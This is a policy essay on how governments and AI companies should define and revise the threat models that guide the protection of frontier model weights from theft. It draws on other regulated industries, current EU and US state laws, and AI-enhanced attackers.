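In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards.

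Companies have good reason to protect their models against ordinary commercial theft, and the largest have the money and skill to do it. The main worry is attackers who would harm the public far more than the company, such as a hostile state or a terrorist group. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

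### The case against government control

Governments can be slow to revise their rules. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of the US security programme for chemical plants, which found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Some operators said the standards no longer applied to their plants. In 2023 the legal authority for the programme expired, and the government could no longer enforce the programme.

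A law should probably require a threat statement and leave its contents to an agency, because a committee can update guidance much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree, but government bodies aren't always this slow. TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in 2026, the third version in three years. This version warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale.

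Another objection is that outsiders can't tell whether a secret framework is demanding enough. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but decided not to publish it. The NRC's compromise, publishing the kinds of weapons but not the numbers, could work for AI if enough company staff were allowed to read the secret part.

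Politicians may also drop a threat as part of a political bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. ARI wants states to keep the power to go further than Congress. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, wants one federal law to replace the states' rules, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Senator Maria Cantwell had just published six principles of her own in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Some of this bargaining may start again because Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

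If Congress set the threat, a senator could easily accept a weaker adversary in exchange for a win on state laws. Giving the decision to an agency would help, but it would not end the bargaining. In 2003, for example, the NRC appeared to adjust the threat it had specified to suit the nuclear industry.

Finally, detailed rules may fit nobody's systems. For example, a single limit on outgoing data would either be too loose to protect one company's isolated laboratory or so strict that it shut down another's public chatbot. This is a strong argument against letting the government choose the measures, but a much weaker one against letting it choose which attacker companies must plan for, because both companies can plan for the same thief and stop that thief in different ways.

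### What RAND found in other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States gets private companies to follow security rules. They compared programmes covering nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They count seven programmes but also draw on an eighth, for cloud services. Between January and March 2025 they interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and they reviewed the published literature.

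They found four elements in every programme. When one was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps.

| Element | What it involves | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Legal authority, money and expert staff | The office enforcing health-data rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose |
| Security requirements | Clear standards for what companies must protect and how | The electricity industry's own standards left out some recognised good practices |
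| Checks on compliance | Audits, reports and tests | Some scanning tools for payment-card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or the loss of a benefit such as government contracts | Some electricity companies did not fully follow their industry's voluntary rules, and Congress made them enforceable in 2005 |

The study can't show which kind of programme works best, because there is little public data on how secure the companies became. Its interviews also included relatively few current employees of AI companies, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. The failures are well documented, though, and several would matter for AI. For example, a government that writes an excellent threat statement but employs too few inspectors will learn little about whether companies can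 defend against the threat it describes.

The study also proposes a principle of proportionality, under which requirements should match both a company's level of risk and its capacity to carry them out. These can conflict when, for example, a start-up with 50 employees builds a model as dangerous as one from a company with 5,000. A spy has the same reason to steal either model, and will probably prefer to target the start-up. If the regulator lets the start-up plan for a weaker spy because it is small, the description of the threat will depend on what the company can afford. The regulator could instead specify the same adversary for both companies and offer the start-up help with vetting and testing, or space in a secure government data centre. If that isn't enough, the start-up should not hold the model.

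Mitch and colleagues outline four possible arrangements for AI. The first is government-enforced standards, which they expect to provide the most security and impose the most burden. Only this outline includes protection against states. The second would make security a condition of selling AI to the federal government, so a company could avoid it by not selling to the government. In the third, the industry would certify its own members, probably against easier standards. The fourth is voluntary cooperation, in which the government could share intelligence, test companies' defences and help vet staff. The researchers don't recommend any one of the four. They think the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers believe AI to be, and that catastrophic risks may justify government-enforced standards.

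### What the law requires now

Three sets of rules apply, or soon will, to the largest developers.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the company say which attackers it plans for? | Regular revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published on 10 July 2025. Voluntary, but a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026 | Yes | Yearly review of the company's framework |
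| California's SB 53 | Signed on 29 September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | No | Yearly review, and the company must describe what would trigger an update |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Largely follows California |

The European code comes closest to requiring a threat model. A company that signs it must set a "security goal" that specifies the attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects, but the company decides how capable they are. A March 2025 draft called for protection equal to at least RAND's SL3, which would have fixed the attacker's resources. Under the final text, two companies can both promise to stop insiders while one means a cleaner and the other means a senior researcher. Anthropic signed the code, and its own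 standard excludes employees with access to the weights.

California's law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against theft or tampering by "internal or external parties", a phrase that includes every possible attacker without describing any of them. A company that breaks its published promises can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so the law gives some force to whatever threat the company chose to name. It could also make companies more cautious about naming one.

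The law requires this framework only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which raises the start-up problem again. It also requires companies to report the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the state may never have a record of a spy who copies a model and uses it quietly.

New York's legislature originally required protection against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", but did not specify how sophisticated. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the law aligned most of it with California's law.

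### A proposed hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal that names no author, would give the US government a much larger role. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level needs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

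Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. The idea comes from the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would check whether each model's safeguards match its hazard level and protect it from theft. This would fill the biggest gap in the current rules, since no company would be the only judge of its own security.

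The scale copies the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. Both start from the harm a release could do. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds and how far the consequences could spread if nothing stopped them. Neither scale specifies who might attempt a theft. An agency could rate a model "level 4" because it can help build a biological weapon, but the agency would still have to decide whether to protect the weights against a gang or an intelligence service. Nuclear security defines the adversary in a separate design basis threat, and a hazard scale for AI would need one too.

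As with microbes, the scale would also work better if it rated each use of a model instead of giving the model a single number.

Six months would be fast. The Energy Department took almost two years to replace its own threat specification after the 2001 attacks, even though it had far more experience guarding uranium than anyone has guarding AI models. A rough first version delivered on time, with a fixed date for the second, would probably be more useful than a careful one in 2029.

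### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this wait. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

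A waiting period would give a company time to test a new model and update its threat statement before the model takes part in research. It would also keep the strongest model on the company's servers longer before a successor replaces it, so its weights would need good protection throughout.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic could gain in this way, because the same cost would be a larger share of a smaller competitor's revenue. If security rules cost every developer $100 million a year, they would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 20 per cent from one that earns $500 million.

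Sacks and Karpf both distrust a rule written by the company it would bind, but Karpf therefore leans towards outside control and Sacks leans away from it. Regulatory capture is a serious danger for a threat statement in particular, because the industry's experts know the systems best and the public may never see the details. But if the government doesn't write a threat statement, the company writes its own and has even more control. To guard against capture, an AI agency could follow GAO's advice to the NRC from the start and keep its threat analysts away from companies' comments on cost.

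### The same attacker with better tools

In 2024, RAND described its OC2 attacker as one person with several weeks and $10,000. That person can now buy much more help. If an AI model does the routine work of nine assistants, one criminal has the working capacity of a ten-person gang. The criminal still lacks a gang's infrastructure and contacts, but a defence that RAND designed against the OC2 attacker may no longer be enough.

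Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the model because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

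These two abilities affect different assumptions in a threat model. Suppose a company installs every security update within 14 days. Each update reveals the flaw it repairs, but a lone attacker needs 30 days to build a working attack from it, so the company installs the update in time. If an AI model cuts those 30 days to one, the company is exposed for up to 13 days after every update, although its procedures and the attacker's budget have not changed. It can close most of that gap by installing updates within a day. If AI also helps attackers find zero-days, the company needs more independent layers of defence against those. Epoch AI's findings in June supported the first change more strongly than the second.

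The restriction did not last long. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. A threat statement reviewed every 12 to 18 months, as the IAEA's is, could have gone unrevised through the whole episode. Better tools also help defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which AI may help companies repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. A revision could therefore make the assumed attacker weaker if defenders improve faster than attackers.

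A threat statement will age better if it includes a date and the attacker's abilities as well as a budget:

> We protect the weights against one skilled person with $10,000, one month and the best AI model on public sale on 1 December 2026. We assume this person can turn a published flaw into a working attack within a day.

A tester can check the second sentence, and can check it again whenever a better model goes on sale.

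### When to revise the threat

OpenAI favours agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules as AI improves. To strengthen them on time, someone has to decide in advance which events will force a revision and how to detect those events. The triggers below are suggestions.

| Trigger | How to observe it | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| A new AI model makes weak attackers more capable | Testers with a $10,000 budget attack a copy of the system, first without the new model and then with it | The abilities of every attacker class |
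| Attackers exploit flaws faster than the company repairs them | Compare the dates of published flaws, working attacks and the company's updates | Update deadlines |
| The company's own model becomes more dangerous | Tests before release and after each major round of further training | Which attackers would want to steal it |
| The model gets new tools or permissions | A register of everything it can reach | What the model could do as an insider |
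| An attack succeeds in a way the threat statement ruled out | Incident reports, warnings from other companies and intelligence agencies | The methods in the statement |
| An equally capable model becomes free to download | Run the same dangerous-capability tests on both | Whether strong protection is still worthwhile |
| Six months pass without any of these | The calendar | Everything |

Some companies already support reviewing risks on a schedule and when models change. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June requiring developers to publish test results whenever they release a model or add a major capability, and a risk report at least every six months. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider updating its reports on its most capable models every six months. It must also revise a report if further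 training changes what a model can do, or if new connections make it riskier. These measures mostly concern the developer's own models, but an attacker may be using someone else's, so each company also needs to test its defences against its competitors' new models.

If important changes come at random times, an agency that reviews its threat statement yearly will notice them six months late on average, and one that reviews it every six months will notice them three months late. The first trigger can reduce the delay to a few weeks, because everyone knows when a new model goes on sale. The fifth is much less reliable, because skilled spies leave no incident to report. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen. An agency could also use these as early warnings and reopen its threat statement whenever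 one comes true.

The company will usually see the third and fourth triggers first, and it has a commercial reason to interpret them generously. An examiner inside the company could watch for them too. Only a government can watch for some of the others, such as a foreign intelligence service starting to recruit AI engineers.

Frequent revision also causes problems. The Energy Department found that its threat changed faster than its sites could build defenses against it. A company should therefore revise different measures at different speeds. It can shorten its update deadline or withdraw a model's permissions within days, but it can't rebuild its walls every six months, so it should build them to withstand more than the current threat. The threat statement should also specify what the company will do while slower work is under way. If testers using a new AI model can break into a server,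 for example, the company could move the weights to a more isolated server, or disconnect the vulnerable one until the repairs pass a new test.
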